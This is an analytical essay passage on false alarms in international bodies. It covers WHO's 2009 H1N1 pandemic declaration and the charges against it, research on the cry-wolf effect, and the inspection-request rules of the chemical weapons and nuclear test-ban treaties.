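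States can also disagree in good faith because their losses differ. Suppose most governments would lose 1 unit from a meeting called on a false alarm, but the country with the outbreak would lose 10 because its neighbours would close their borders. If each would lose 50 from a miss, the other governments should want to meet when the probability of a real emergency is above 2 per cent, and the affected country only when it is above 17 per cent. At 5 per cent they will disagree, though each applies the rule correctly to its own losses.

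A dishonest caller can also use the rule. If missing a real emergency would do a million times as much harm as holding an unnecessary meeting, a one-in-a-million chance of an emergency is enough to convene, and almost any rumour meets that standard. Some dangers may be that large, so drafters can't cap the harm a caller may claim. But they can require the caller to explain how a meeting would reduce the danger, which is harder to invent than a frightening worst case.

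The rule also leaves out the option of waiting. If a laboratory will have results on Thursday and little can go wrong before then, it may be better to wait even when the probability is above the threshold.

The most serious difficulty arises when an alarm does more than call a meeting. A false alarm does much more harm if it also closes factories or commits governments to large purchases. If a miss does only 5 times as much harm as a false alarm, the probability of an emergency needed to justify the alarm rises from 2 per cent to 17 per cent. A 10 per cent chance then justifies a meeting but not the purchases, so a single trigger for both would either commit governments to unjustified purchases or fail to call a justified meeting.

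### The influenza alarm of 2009

In April 2009 Mexico and the United States reported infections with a new influenza virus, H1N1, known as swine flu. WHO responded with two separate alarms. Its Director-General, Margaret Chan, declared the first PHEIC under the revised Health Regulations, and WHO moved up its six-phase scale for influenza pandemics. The dates below come from WHO and from IP-Watch's *Committee examines undue influence coordination in WHO avian flu response* (2010).

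| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| 25 April 2009 | Emergency Committee meets for the first time; Chan declares a PHEIC |
| 27 April | WHO moves from phase 3 to phase 4 and decides that containment is no longer possible |
| 29 April | Phase 5 |
| 5 June | The committee meets again; WHO stays at phase 5 |
| 11 June | Phase 6, a pandemic |
| 10 August 2010 | WHO ends both alarms |

WHO's top two pandemic phases depended on how far the virus had spread, regardless of how ill it made people. Phase 5 required sustained spread in two countries in one WHO region, and phase 6 also required it in a second region. By 11 June, 74 countries and territories had confirmed cases.

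The early evidence on severity was frightening. Of 899 patients in Mexican hospitals between late March and 1 June, 58 became critically ill, and 41 per cent of those died. The disease affected young people unusually badly. In August a panel of advisers to the US president described a possible scenario in which 30,000 to 90,000 Americans would die. *Community Mitigation Guidelines to Prevent Pandemic Influenza* (2017) gives a later estimate of about 12,000 deaths, one-fifth of the midpoint of that range.

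WHO's own statements were calmer. On the day WHO declared phase 6, Chan said she expected a pandemic of moderate severity, at least in its early days, and that the overwhelming majority of patients had mild symptoms and recovered fully. Two days earlier, her adviser Keiji Fukuda had told reporters that moving to phase 6 would not mean people were getting sicker.

However, governments had tied their plans to WHO's pandemic phase, so a statement that the disease was moderate could not undo the effects of declaring phase 6. Several European countries had "sleeping contracts" with vaccine makers that took effect when WHO declared a pandemic. Klaus Stöhr, who had run WHO's pandemic planning until 2007, said that phase 6 was meant to set national plans in motion "whether they thought it was urgent or not".

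### The charges against WHO

By late 2009 the disease had proved mild for most people, and some countries had vaccine left over, partly because planners had expected to need two doses per person and one was enough in most cases. In December a German epidemiologist, Wolfgang Wodarg, introduced a motion entitled "Faked pandemics" in the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, which is made up of national parliamentarians from 47 states. The assembly's health committee held hearings and approved a report by the British member Paul Flynn in June 2010. Flynn told the committee that "this was a pandemic that never really was", according to PACE (2010), the assembly's press service.

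In *The handling of the H1N1 pandemic*, Flynn (2010) charged that WHO had vastly overrated the danger, changed the definition of a pandemic, kept its advisers' names secret and possibly let drug companies influence it. He said this caused needless fear and wasted large sums of public money.

WHO had meanwhile asked a committee of outside experts to review its conduct. The committee's chairman, Harvey Fineberg, headed the US Institute of Medicine and had co-written a 1978 study of an earlier swine flu affair. The committee depended on WHO staff for many of its briefings, but it had free access to internal documents and took testimony in public, including from Flynn. It reported in 2011 that WHO had performed well in many ways but had some shortcomings, and it found "no evidence of malfeasance".

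#### The definition

On 4 May 2009 WHO removed the phrase "enormous numbers of deaths and illness" from a web page's description of an influenza pandemic, without marking the change. A spokeswoman later said that the old definition had been an error, while Fukuda insisted that WHO had not changed its definition.

The review committee compared WHO's planning guides from 1999, 2005 and 2009 and found that none had made severity a required part of a pandemic. This is a generous reading of the 1999 guide, under which WHO would declare a pandemic when disease patterns showed that "serious morbidity and mortality is likely" in at least one part of the population. The 2005 guide also listed severity among the factors WHO might consider in choosing between phases 3, 4 and 5. The 2009 guide was the first to separate severity clearly from the phases. WHO began working on it well before the outbreak,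 so it did not rewrite the rules to fit H1N1.

Flynn reported that some experts thought WHO could declare a pandemic so early only because it had dropped severity as a criterion. In January 2010, the risk-communication consultants Sandman and Lanard argued instead that WHO would have had to declare a pandemic much sooner under the older guides, because the new guide added a demanding test of geographical spread. They seem to be right, since the early Mexican cases arguably met the 1999 test, including its severity requirement, within weeks.

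The charge that WHO changed the definition in order to declare a pandemic is therefore wrong, but the complaint about its candour is still valid. WHO edited a public description during an emergency without notice, then defended itself by relying on a narrow meaning of the word "definition". Sandman and Lanard thought that by refusing to concede this minor point, WHO had made it easier for people to believe the more serious charge.

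#### Drug companies and secret advisers

Vaccine makers earned a great deal from the declaration, and WHO would not name the members of the Emergency Committee that advised it, saying it wanted to protect them from outside pressure. According to PACE, the editor of the *British Medical Journal* told Flynn's committee in June 2010 about her journal's finding that scientists who wrote WHO's main advice on stockpiling influenza vaccines and medicines had earlier been paid by drug companies that could gain from it. WHO published the Emergency Committee's names only when the pandemic ended in August. Five members and one adviser had declared potential conflicts of interest, but WHO had considered none serious enough to exclude them.

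The review committee found no sign in interviews or documents that companies had influenced WHO's decisions, and said that no critic had produced direct evidence of it. This doesn't completely settle the matter, because improper influence may leave no documents. But the timing also counts against the charge. An organisation trying to activate vaccine contracts had little reason to wait, yet after the Emergency Committee met on 5 June, WHO waited until 11 June, when sustained spread in more than one region was undeniable.

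The complaint about secrecy was justified, and the review committee largely shared it. It recommended that WHO publish the names and relevant interests of future Emergency Committee members when it proposes to appoint them. It also criticised the move to phase 5, which Chan made after conferring with only three members of the Emergency Committee. WHO made the suspicion worse by taking almost five months to publicly answer the charge of industry influence.

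#### Overstated danger

The claim that WHO exaggerated the danger at the start relies on hindsight. As the review committee put it, critics can fairly judge WHO only on what it knew at the time, and severity was still very uncertain when governments had to order vaccine. The first doses arrived about five months after work on them began, so a government that waited for good evidence of severity would have received vaccine too late for it to be much use.

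Fukuda defended the response by saying that a moderate pandemic with ample vaccine was better than a severe one without enough. This applies the convening rule to vaccine and is a good argument for ordering early, but it doesn't explain why WHO was slow to soften its warnings once the evidence improved. Before 2009, WHO had often said that a mild pandemic could kill between 2 million and 7.4 million people. Sandman and Lanard complained that it never told the public that H1N1 looked likely to kill far fewer unless the virus became more dangerous. Stöhr thought that WHO had missed the signs from the southern hemisphere's winter in mid-2009.

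WHO had some reason for caution, because the virus could still have mutated and later waves can be worse. But it could have explained this while admitting that the first wave was mild. Instead, it stopped its routine press conferences after declaring phase 6, a decision that the review committee called ill-advised.

### How many people died

By the end of August 2010, WHO had received reports of 18,449 laboratory-confirmed deaths from the 2009 influenza pandemic. Doctors test only a minority of people who die of influenza, so the count that made the alarm look absurd was too low. In *Global Mortality Estimates for the 2009 Influenza Pandemic from the GLaMOR Project*, Simonsen, Spreeuwenberg and colleagues (2013) used death records to look for extra deaths while the virus was circulating. Their WHO-funded study modelled 20 countries, then used characteristics such as age structure, income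 and the number of doctors to estimate deaths in the rest of the world.

One study estimated that H1N1 caused between 123,000 and 203,000 respiratory deaths in the last nine months of 2009, roughly seven to eleven times the confirmed number. An earlier study using a different method reached a similar but wider range. An ordinary influenza season kills between 148,000 and 249,000 people by the same measure, so the pandemic's toll was about normal, but its victims were much younger. People under 65 made up at least 62 per cent of the pandemic deaths, compared with 19 per cent in an ordinary season. By the first study's central estimates, that is about 117,000 deaths under 65, compared with about 40,000 in an ordinary season.

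The death rate also varied greatly by country. Mexico and Argentina lost about 5 people per 100,000, while France, Germany and Spain averaged 0.3. This may help explain why European politicians attacked the alarm most strongly, since their voters had seen a vaccination campaign and very little disease.

Whether the 2009 alarm was false depends on what people took it to mean. WHO used phase 6 to mean that a new virus was spreading around the world, which was true. But it had spent years describing a catastrophe on the scale of earlier pandemics, which killed from about 1 million people in 1968 to about 50 million in 1918. If people took phase 6 to mean a catastrophe on that scale, the alarm was false.

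Successful prevention explains little of the difference. Simonsen and colleagues note that the pandemic vaccine came too late to affect deaths in 2009, and WHO had given up on containment within days. Antiviral drugs and local measures such as school closures may have saved some lives. When the pandemic ended, Chan credited "pure good luck", because the virus had not become more lethal or widely resistant to the main drug. She also praised the vaccine and the preparations.

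The April declaration easily passes the convening rule. It brought experts together and led to non-binding advice while young adults were dying of an unknown virus. The June decision is harder to judge because it also activated contracts. It was still defensible on the evidence from Mexico, but governments had made an error far more expensive by tying their purchases to a measure of geographical spread. They share the blame for that with WHO. The EU's disease agency, ECDC, noted in *WHO's Final Report on the functioning of the International Health Regulations (IHR)* that the plans assumed a severe pandemic and lacked flexibility.

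### What the episode changed

Flynn's committee warned that public confidence in health advice would plummet, which could be disastrous in a worse pandemic. The review committee thought WHO had lost some trust by being secretive about the Emergency Committee and conflicts of interest. Fineberg later wrote that WHO's failure to acknowledge legitimate criticism had undermined its credibility, according to *An overview on the global response to the 2009 H1N1 pandemic*, published by Science in the net. These are plausible opinions from people who followed the episode closely, but they don't measure how much the public trusted WHO before and after.

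Leftover vaccine is weak evidence that people distrusted WHO. The review committee reported that interest had faded in some countries by the time supplies were plentiful. People may have lost interest because they stopped believing WHO or because they saw that their neighbours had recovered.

The effect on WHO's methods is better documented. According to WHO's *Role of the IHR in the H1N1 Outbreak and Response*, the World Health Assembly, where WHO's member states vote, urged governments to support the review's 15 recommendations, one of which was to measure severity. WHO then developed a tool that separately rates how easily influenza spreads, how seriously ill it makes people and how much it burdens health services. Both *Establishing thresholds and parameters for pandemic influenza severity assessment, Australia* and *Implementing the World Health Organization Pandemic Influenza Severity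 Assessment framework*, a study from Singapore, trace the tool to the lessons of 2009.

Separate ratings for spread and severity let a government respond to a fast but mild virus without buying vaccine for everyone. They work less well at the start of an outbreak, when a decision is most urgent. In 2009 Mexico and some other countries at first sent every patient to hospital to slow the spread, so officials could learn little from hospital admissions about how dangerous the virus was. If WHO had to establish severity before raising any alarm, it would avoid some false alarms but delay many true ones. The review committee therefore advised it to keep defining a pandemic by spread and to report severity alongside.

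It is much less clear whether the criticism made WHO more hesitant. Its slowness to declare an emergency over Ebola in 2018 and 2019 is consistent with this, but its committee cited concerns about border closures and about whether a declaration would be useful. The concern about border closures may be linked to 2009, when several countries banned pork from Mexico, the United States and Canada despite international bodies' assurances that it was safe. Memories of those bans could have made the committee wary of declarations even if its members did not know of Flynn's report.

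## Whether false alarms weaken the response to later ones

Flynn's committee feared that the 2009 influenza alarm would lead people to ignore the next one. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect, after Aesop's fable of the shepherd boy whose neighbours stop coming when he shouts. The argument for it has four premises:

1. Some alarms prove false.
2. The audience notices.
3. Those who notice trust the source less.
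4. People who trust a source less respond less to its next alarm.

If all four hold, a needless meeting wastes the delegates' time and also makes the next real emergency more dangerous. If any of them fails, that conclusion doesn't follow, though the response may still weaken for some other reason.

Alert fatigue is one such reason. It doesn't depend on the first or third premise, because people can tire of alarms that are all true. One way to tell fatigue from credibility loss is to consider how governments would respond to an alarm from someone new. In the river treaty example, the downstream state's fifth call of the year drew only junior staff. If a third state with a clean record had made that call, governments that had stopped believing the downstream ministry would have sent their ambassadors again, but governments that were tired of meetings would still have sent junior staff.

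### Do people notice false alarms?

Much of the field evidence comes from tornado warnings in the United States, because the National Weather Service issues many of them and records whether a tornado followed. About three in four are false alarms. Safety alarms often have rates this high. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that designers set the threshold low to miss as few critical events as possible.

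The second premise is much weaker. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, interviewed 804 people by telephone within about a month of 17 weather events. When asked how frequent false alarms were in their area, 65 per cent answered 1 or 2 on a scale of 10, although more than half the warnings had been false in most of these areas. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, conducted an online survey of 4,162 adults in the southeastern United States. On average, respondents estimated their local false-alarm rate at 39 per cent, while the actual rate for their counties was about 87 per cent. Their estimates did not correlate with the actual local rates.

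One likely reason is that the Weather Service broadcasts its warnings but doesn't announce afterwards that a warning was false. People also disagree about what a false alarm is. In the telephone interviews, 41 per cent described a reasonable warning about something that then didn't happen, while 35 per cent described an unjustified warning, and a few of this second group spoke of lies.

Governments that have sent a delegation to an emergency meeting will notice if there was no emergency. The second premise, that recipients notice false alarms, is therefore more likely to hold for treaties than for tornado warnings. The low awareness in these surveys is no reason for a body that convenes states to worry less about false alarms.

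### Do they lose trust?

In *False Alarms and Missed Events*, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) found that people who thought their warning system inaccurate trusted the Weather Service less, and that people who trusted it less were less likely to say they would protect themselves in a hypothetical storm. An earlier conference paper by Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2013) describes a survey of 4,006 people in tornado-prone regions. The 2015 findings support the third and fourth premises, but only with what people said about themselves. Distrust may also precede the belief that warnings are inaccurate, because someone who dislikes the forecasters may remember their errors better. Consistent with this, Trainor and colleagues found that people with more trust in local forecasters reported fewer false alarms.

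About 44 per cent of Lim's respondents agreed that after a false alarm they would be more critical of future warnings, but 58 per cent agreed that they would be more likely to listen and follow directions. Respondents mostly reported relief and gratitude, and were no angrier than during the warning. People who have just escaped a tornado may see the alarm as a service, but a government is unlikely to feel that way if its neighbours have just blocked its exports over a rumour.

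### Do they respond less?

In early laboratory work in the 1970s, the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz threatened volunteers with pain, cancelled the threat, and measured how much they feared a second, similar one. They feared it less, though fear is only an indirect measure of whether people will act. In *Cry Wolf* (1984), Breznitz treated this loss of credibility as a basic harm of false alarms.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornado casualties across the United States from 1986 onwards. It found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with higher false-alarm ratios, after allowing for the strength of the storm and the length of the warning. Trainor and colleagues cite work in which the same two economists estimated the increase at 29 to 40 per cent. But casualties are only an indirect measure of whether people ignore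 warnings, and areas with many false alarms may differ in ways that a regression misses.

The telephone interviews come closer to measuring behaviour because people described what they had just done. Each extra percentage point in the county's false-alarm ratio was associated with about 2 per cent lower odds of taking any protective action, or about 18 per cent lower odds over ten points. Trainor and colleagues believed this was the first direct evidence of its kind and urged significant caution about it.

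The study's caution was justified. The response rate was only 11 per cent. The 804 people lived in the areas of 17 events, so the analysis compares a small number of false-alarm ratios. Its listed controls did not include how violent each storm was. The ratio covered the year of the event itself, so a county where the tornado never came would tend to have a higher ratio, and its residents also had less reason to shelter. People's own impression of the false-alarm rate did not predict what they did, which is odd, because it should have if false alarms weaken the response by reducing trust.

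Lim and colleagues found no such effect. Neither the county's false-alarm ratio nor the number of warnings predicted whether people said they had taken action, which is evidence against both credibility loss and alert fatigue. Noisy data don't seem to explain this, because a rough calculation from the published figures suggests that these surveys should have detected an effect as large as the one in the telephone interviews. People who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to act, but this is hard to interpret because people who thought the alerts accurate were also more likely to act. Some respondents may give high answers to every question, which could explain both results.

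### The road-salt experiment

In a laboratory, experimenters can vary the false-alarm rate while keeping everything else the same. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, had students run a town's winter road service. Each night the students could salt the roads for $1,000 or risk a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell below freezing. At these prices, salting pays when the chance of freezing temperatures is at least 20 per cent. A computer aid advised the students, and the experimenters varied how readily it recommended salting.

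| Chance of frost at which the aid advised salt | Nights it advised salt, out of 60 | False alarms | Freezing nights missed, out of 18 | Trust (1 to 6) | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

A compliance score of 1.00 means that students made the advised choice no more often than a comparison group that got no advice. The aid that gave the most false alarms scored poorly, as in the fable. But the aid with the fewest false alarms had no influence, probably because it missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights. Students trusted that aid as much as any other and still did not follow it, so trust leads to response less reliably than the fourth premise implies.

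Making the aid slightly less cautious, from 20 to 30 per cent, had no significant effect on what students did. PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* quotes the researchers as calling the findings the first controlled evidence of a cry-wolf effect in weather decisions, though the effect was moderate. False-alarm rates varied only between 53 and 68 per cent, so the experiment did not test what happens when nearly every alarm is true.

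### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Fear, stated intentions, remembered behaviour and deaths do not necessarily rise and fall together. The students also saw the result of every decision and were penalized for every mistake, while most householders never learn how many warnings were false. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports equally mixed findings on collision warnings. In some simulator studies false alarms made drivers comply less, in others compliance stayed about the same, and in one an unreliable system had an advantage, because drivers who had learned to ignore it were less affected when it missed a hazard.

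How disruptive the response is probably matters as well. Under the rule for when to convene, an alarm that is true 13 per cent of the time is still worth acting on if a miss does at least about seven times as much harm as a needless response. Going down to the cellar for half an hour may well pass that test, while mobilising an army or closing a port may not. A sensible audience could therefore tolerate a high false-alarm rate when the response is easy and stop responding when it is disruptive. A more accurate alarm or a less disruptive first response would change this, but urging people to stay alert would not, because the problem isn't inattention.

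On this evidence, false alarms probably weaken the response when people notice them and bear the consequences. There is much less support for the popular belief that people stop listening to a source after a few needless alarms.

### When there are simply too many

Hospitals are the standard example of alert fatigue. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, a systematic review from 2020, covers seven studies of 389 nurses, mostly in intensive care, in five countries. In one group, 95 per cent often felt burdened by alarms, and 59 per cent blamed badly set thresholds. The review also links false alarms to lower trust in the monitors, so it doesn't separate fatigue from credibility loss. All seven studies used questionnaires or interviews, which are better evidence of how nurses feel than of how many alarms they miss.

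The counties in Lim's surveys had about 12 or 13 tornado warnings in five years, which may be too few to cause fatigue. WHO declared seven PHEICs between 2009 and late 2023, or about one every two years. If fatigue occurs in a treaty body, it is more likely to affect the officials who sort incoming reports than the ministers who hear only the few alarms passed on to them.

### Takáts's model of reports that stop informing

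Penalties for failing to report can flood those officials with reports. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) studies this problem in the reporting of money laundering. Banks monitor their customers' transactions and report suspicious ones to a government agency, which uses the reports to choose whom to investigate. The agency relies on banks because they know more about which transactions look suspicious. A bank that fails to report laundering faces a fine.

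The mechanism is easiest to see in a simplified version with invented numbers. Suppose a report costs the bank 10 to file and every unreported case of laundering comes to light. The bank will then file a report if

chance of laundering × fine > 10.

Among its customers' transactions, 100 each have a 50 per cent chance of being laundering, 1,000 each have a 5 per cent chance, and 10,000 each have a 0.2 per cent chance. The agency can investigate 200 reports and can't tell them apart.

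| Fine | Reports filed | Laundering cases among them | Share that are real | Cases the agency finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 50% | 50 |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 100 | 9% | About 18 |
| 10,000 | 11,100 | 120 | 1% | About 2 |

As the fine rises, the bank reports more transactions, but the agency finds less. A report is informative partly because the bank left other transactions out. Once the bank reports everything, the agency knows no more about where to look than if the bank had reported nothing.

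A government that faces a severe penalty for hiding outbreaks will hide fewer of them, but it may also report even trivial illnesses, which complicates the case for punishing concealment. Takáts proposes lower fines and a fee for each report.

The result depends on the reports all looking alike. If the bank ranked its suspicions honestly, the agency would investigate the 100 worst first, and the other 11,000 would do no harm. But a bank that fears a fine has a reason to mark every report as urgent. Adding a box for the level of suspicion therefore won't help unless someone checks how banks use it.

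Reporting data partly support the model. In the 2000s, reports increased in most countries while their quality fell. In the Netherlands, reports became fewer and better, perhaps because regulators there relied more on cooperation with banks than on the threat of sanctions. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared Italian banks before and after inspections, using confidential data on the quantity and quality of their reports. Inspected banks filed more reports, and the increase was not limited to poor ones.

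The Italian result is evidence that pressure on banks doesn't always produce useless reports. It is compatible with Takáts's warning, which is about excessive fines. In the simplified version, raising the fine from 100 to 1,000 doubles the number of real cases among the reports, and an agency with enough investigators would welcome the increase. Inspectors may also teach a bank what to look for, which a fine doesn't do.

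### From householders to governments

Unlike householders and students, governments employ experts who can read the evidence behind an alarm and judge whether the caller acted reasonably, which should protect honest callers. But governments are also few in number and know one another, so they remember which state made a mistake.

A government that doesn't want to act can also cite old false alarms as a respectable excuse, whether or not they changed its opinion. At the Human Rights Council in 2009, Sri Lanka's ambassador answered allegations of war crimes by recalling the false claims about Iraq's weapons from six years earlier, using them against the states that had made them. His government would probably have rejected the allegations anyway.

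Russia's four rejected requests for Security Council meetings received four, five, three and six votes, in that order. If each failed request had reduced Russia's credibility, support should have fallen steadily, and it didn't. This is weak evidence, however, because the requests concerned different subjects and members may have made up their minds about Russia long before.

Historians of intelligence warning often cite the Arab-Israeli war of 1973. Israel raised its readiness that spring, at considerable expense, over signs of an Egyptian attack that didn't come. In October it mobilised fully only on the day Egypt and Syria attacked. Israeli military intelligence had doubted in the spring that war was coming, so the false alarm made it more credible when it wrongly doubted again in October. But its analysts also had a separate reason for doubt, because they firmly believed Egypt would not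 attack before it had better aircraft and missiles. Leaders might therefore have hesitated in October even without the false alarm.

Aid agencies may be a closer match than householders, because they are organisations that must commit money before a disaster. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) reports that hazards with a high false-alarm ratio become less effective over time at triggering such early action. This fits the point about cost, since releasing aid costs much more than going down to a cellar.

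### Remedies

#### Stating a probability

Adding the chance of frost to the advice improved both compliance and decisions in the road-salt experiment. Among students whose aid used the correct 20 per cent threshold, the compliance score was 1.20 with a stated probability and 1.11 without. Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, found a similar result with 240 students, who each played 100 rounds of a game in which they could pay a fixed cost to avoid a possible loss. Flat advice, which gave no probability, was more prone to the cry-wolf effect than a probability because it conveyed a certainty that events then contradicted. Probabilities were better at getting students to abandon their usual choice, while flat advice was better at getting them to keep to it. Giving students both kept most of the benefit of each.

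A probability alone can also make people too relaxed. In related trials of the salting game, students shown a roughly 20 per cent chance of frost salted less often than students shown only a temperature, although salting was the cheaper choice. An emergency request should therefore state how likely the danger is and what the caller wants done about it.

A government that calls an emergency meeting makes its own estimate of how likely the threat is to be real, and other governments have difficulty checking that estimate. Weather forecasters make thousands of forecasts, so anyone can check whether it freezes on a fifth of the nights when they said 20 per cent. If a state raises ten alarms in good faith, each with a 10 per cent chance of being real, there is about a one-in-three chance that all ten prove false, which would leave it with the same record as a state that invented all ten.

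#### Graded alerts

During COVID-19, WHO's Director-General, its Emergency Committee and several governments raised the idea of adding levels to the PHEIC. An intermediate level would let WHO signal concern without causing all the economic damage of a full declaration, and would embarrass WHO less if the alarm proved needless.

Wenham, Kavanagh and colleagues, in *Problematic Traffic Light Approaches to Public Health Emergencies of International Concern (PHEICs)*, object that outbreaks would get stuck at amber. WHO would need indicators to separate the levels at a time when data are poorest, and governments would press it even harder not to move to red. Their evidence comes from three scales in other fields:

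- The international scale for hunger has five phases. In Somalia in 2011, people came to treat the middle phases as normal, and little happened until the declaration of famine. In Venezuela, the scale did not operate for lack of data.
- The US terrorism alert had five colours, stayed at yellow for its last five years and never reached green. The government abolished it because the warnings gave people nothing to act on.
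- The UN's scale for humanitarian emergencies has three levels, but only the highest has been shown to bring a faster response and more resources.

Graded alerts failed in these cases, but a single alarm might not have done better in the same fields. Graded alerts don't always get stuck, since WHO's influenza scale moved from phase 3 to phase 6 in under seven weeks in 2009. The lower levels of all three scales also required little of anyone, a weakness that drafters could avoid. An intermediate level would be useful before the situation became worse if it released money for laboratories or obliged neighbouring states to send experts.

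Wenham and colleagues reply that the real problem is political, because governments ignore WHO's advice even after a full declaration, and adding alert levels won't change that. They would rather attach consequences to the existing alarm, such as automatic funding or a mandatory meeting of the Security Council. This would make a PHEIC harder to ignore, but it would also make a false alarm more damaging and give governments more reason to resist a declaration.

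The 2024 amendments added a level above the PHEIC instead of below it. There was evidently demand for a higher level. When the Director-General called COVID-19 a "pandemic" in March 2020, many people took it as an escalation, although the word had no legal force. The risk is that governments will now treat the PHEIC as an intermediate warning and wait for a "pandemic emergency" before they do anything expensive. On the other hand, WHO may find the PHEIC easier to declare now that it is no longer the highest alarm. The quick declaration on Bundibugyo in 2026 is consistent with this, though Tedros gave reasons specific to the outbreak.

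#### A closed first meeting

A body could hold its first meeting about any alarm in private and open the second to the public if the evidence supports the alarm. The caller would risk less embarrassment and might come forward sooner, and a caller who only wanted an audience would not get one. The public would also hear fewer false alarms. But the same governments would still attend every meeting, so this would do little to prevent fatigue or keep them from losing trust in the caller.

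Privacy can also last too long, as it did when the Security Council discussed Tigray only behind closed doors for months. Setting a fixed date for disclosing that a meeting was held and why would limit this, but it would protect the caller somewhat less.

#### Automatic expiry

People stop noticing an alarm that stays in force for years, as they did with the yellow terrorism alert. WHO declared a PHEIC over polio in 2014 and kept it in force for more than a decade. If alarms expired after a set period unless the body that issued them renewed them, an alarm in force would mean that the body had recently judged the danger to be real.

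An alarm should have an explanation when it ends, as well as an end date. In 2018 the authorities in Hawaii sent out a false warning of a missile attack and took 38 minutes to withdraw it. UCI News describes a study of Twitter messages in which anxiety persisted after officials posted corrections, partly because some people did not know whether to believe them. If an alarm expires without an explanation, governments have to guess whether the danger has passed or the members couldn't agree to renew it. Each renewal also gives opponents another chance to end a justified alarm, so expiry dates suit short emergencies better than sieges and slow epidemics.

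#### Published reviews

After each alarm, a body could publish what the caller knew, whether the call was reasonable and what the response achieved. This would help honest callers most, because people who see a good reason for a false alarm have less cause to discount the next one. The answers Trainor and colleagues received when they asked people what a false alarm was suggest that many already distinguish between false alarms with and without a good reason.

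Explanations may not persuade people much. In a follow-up study, Bolton and Katok told students how the advice in their game was worked out, and found little evidence that this could replace stating the probability. A review of a specific alarm gives more detail than a general explanation of the method, and diplomats have more reason to read it than students playing for small sums. Even so, a review probably won't restore trust by itself.

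Reviewers also need to examine missed alarms and reports that staff set aside. If they examine only the meetings that took place, every error they find will be a needless alarm, and officials will learn to raise fewer alarms, including justified ones.

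## Evidence requirements and votes that screen requests

A published review comes too late to prevent a needless meeting, so a body has to screen requests before it acts on them, either by requiring evidence from the caller or by letting members vote.

An evidence requirement can cover the content of a request, the source of the evidence, the standard of proof or prior consultation. The river treaty, for example, could require the downstream state to say where and when the fish died and which clause it thinks its neighbour broke. It could limit the evidence to water samples from a certified laboratory, or require the state to show that a leak is more likely than not. It could also require the state to ask its neighbour for an explanation before calling the council.

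A rule about what a request must contain would not have stopped the ministry that knew about the algae and called the council anyway, because it could truthfully fill in the place and date. Requiring a standard of proof might have stopped it, but would also have stopped the honest ministry that was still waiting for laboratory results.

An official can check the content of a request within hours and without taking sides. Deciding whether the evidence is convincing is partly political, and governments usually reserve that decision for a council of member states, where alliances can influence it.

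The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) and the CTBT both divide the work in this way. Their rules are probably stricter than rules for requesting a meeting need to be, because they screen requests for inspections, which are more intrusive. Inspectors enter a country, take samples and may come across secrets unrelated to the treaty.

### Chemical weapons: a vote to stop

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member state can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state, declared or not. The convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* lists what the request must contain. It must identify the accused state, the inspectors' point of entry, the size and type of the site, and the observer the requesting state wants to send. It must also explain the concern, including the treaty provisions at stake, the circumstances of the suspected breach and "all appropriate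 information" behind the suspicion.

The exact location can come later, as long as the accused state learns it at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive. This preserves some surprise, but members may have to vote on a request before they know which site it concerns.

The request goes to the Executive Council and the Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) at the same time. The Director-General acknowledges it within an hour, checks that it is complete and, if necessary, helps the requesting state complete it. Preparations then begin. The text does not require the Director-General to judge whether the allegation is likely to be true.

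Under *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, the Executive Council has 12 hours to halt the inspection, and can do so only if three quarters of all its members consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the convention. This is a stop vote, meaning that a request goes ahead unless enough members vote against it. The council has 41 members, so stopping a request takes 31 votes, and every member who is absent or undecided helps the requesting state.

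Neither the requesting state nor the accused state may vote, but blocking an inspection still takes 31 votes. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002), the proceedings of a workshop of 28 experts, points out that an excluded council member therefore counts in effect as a vote for the inspection. If neither state sits on the council, the inspection goes ahead when 11 members decline to vote against it. If both do, only 9 of the other 39 members need to decline.

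The twelve-hour deadline makes a stop vote even harder. Tucker notes that many delegates were based in Brussels rather than The Hague, where the OPCW is, and might not get instructions from their capitals in time. A short deadline suits a real emergency, but it gives governments very little time to examine a suspicious request.

### Nuclear tests: a vote to approve

The CTBT is much stricter about the source of the evidence. A request must be based on data from the treaty's own monitoring network, technical information from a state's satellites and sensors ("national technical means"), or both, so a defector's story would presumably not be enough.

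*Commentary on National Implementation Measures for On-site Inspections* (Tabassi, Lampalzer and colleagues, 2013) lists what an inspection request must contain. The requesting state must give the coordinates and estimated time of the event, its probable environment (underground or underwater, for example) and the boundaries of a search area no larger than 1,000 square kilometres. It must also provide all the data it relies on, and either report the result of consulting the accused state or explain why it did not consult.

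The Director-General acknowledges the request within 2 hours, passes it to the accused state within 6 and sends it to all other parties within 24. The Director-General also asks the accused state for an explanation, which is due within 72 hours. The Executive Council has to decide within 96 hours of receiving the original request, so if the accused state takes the full 72 hours, members have a day or less to consider the answer. The 96 hours don't restart if the requesting state has to correct its paperwork, according to *Article IV*, an analysis of the treaty's verification rules that gives the US view.

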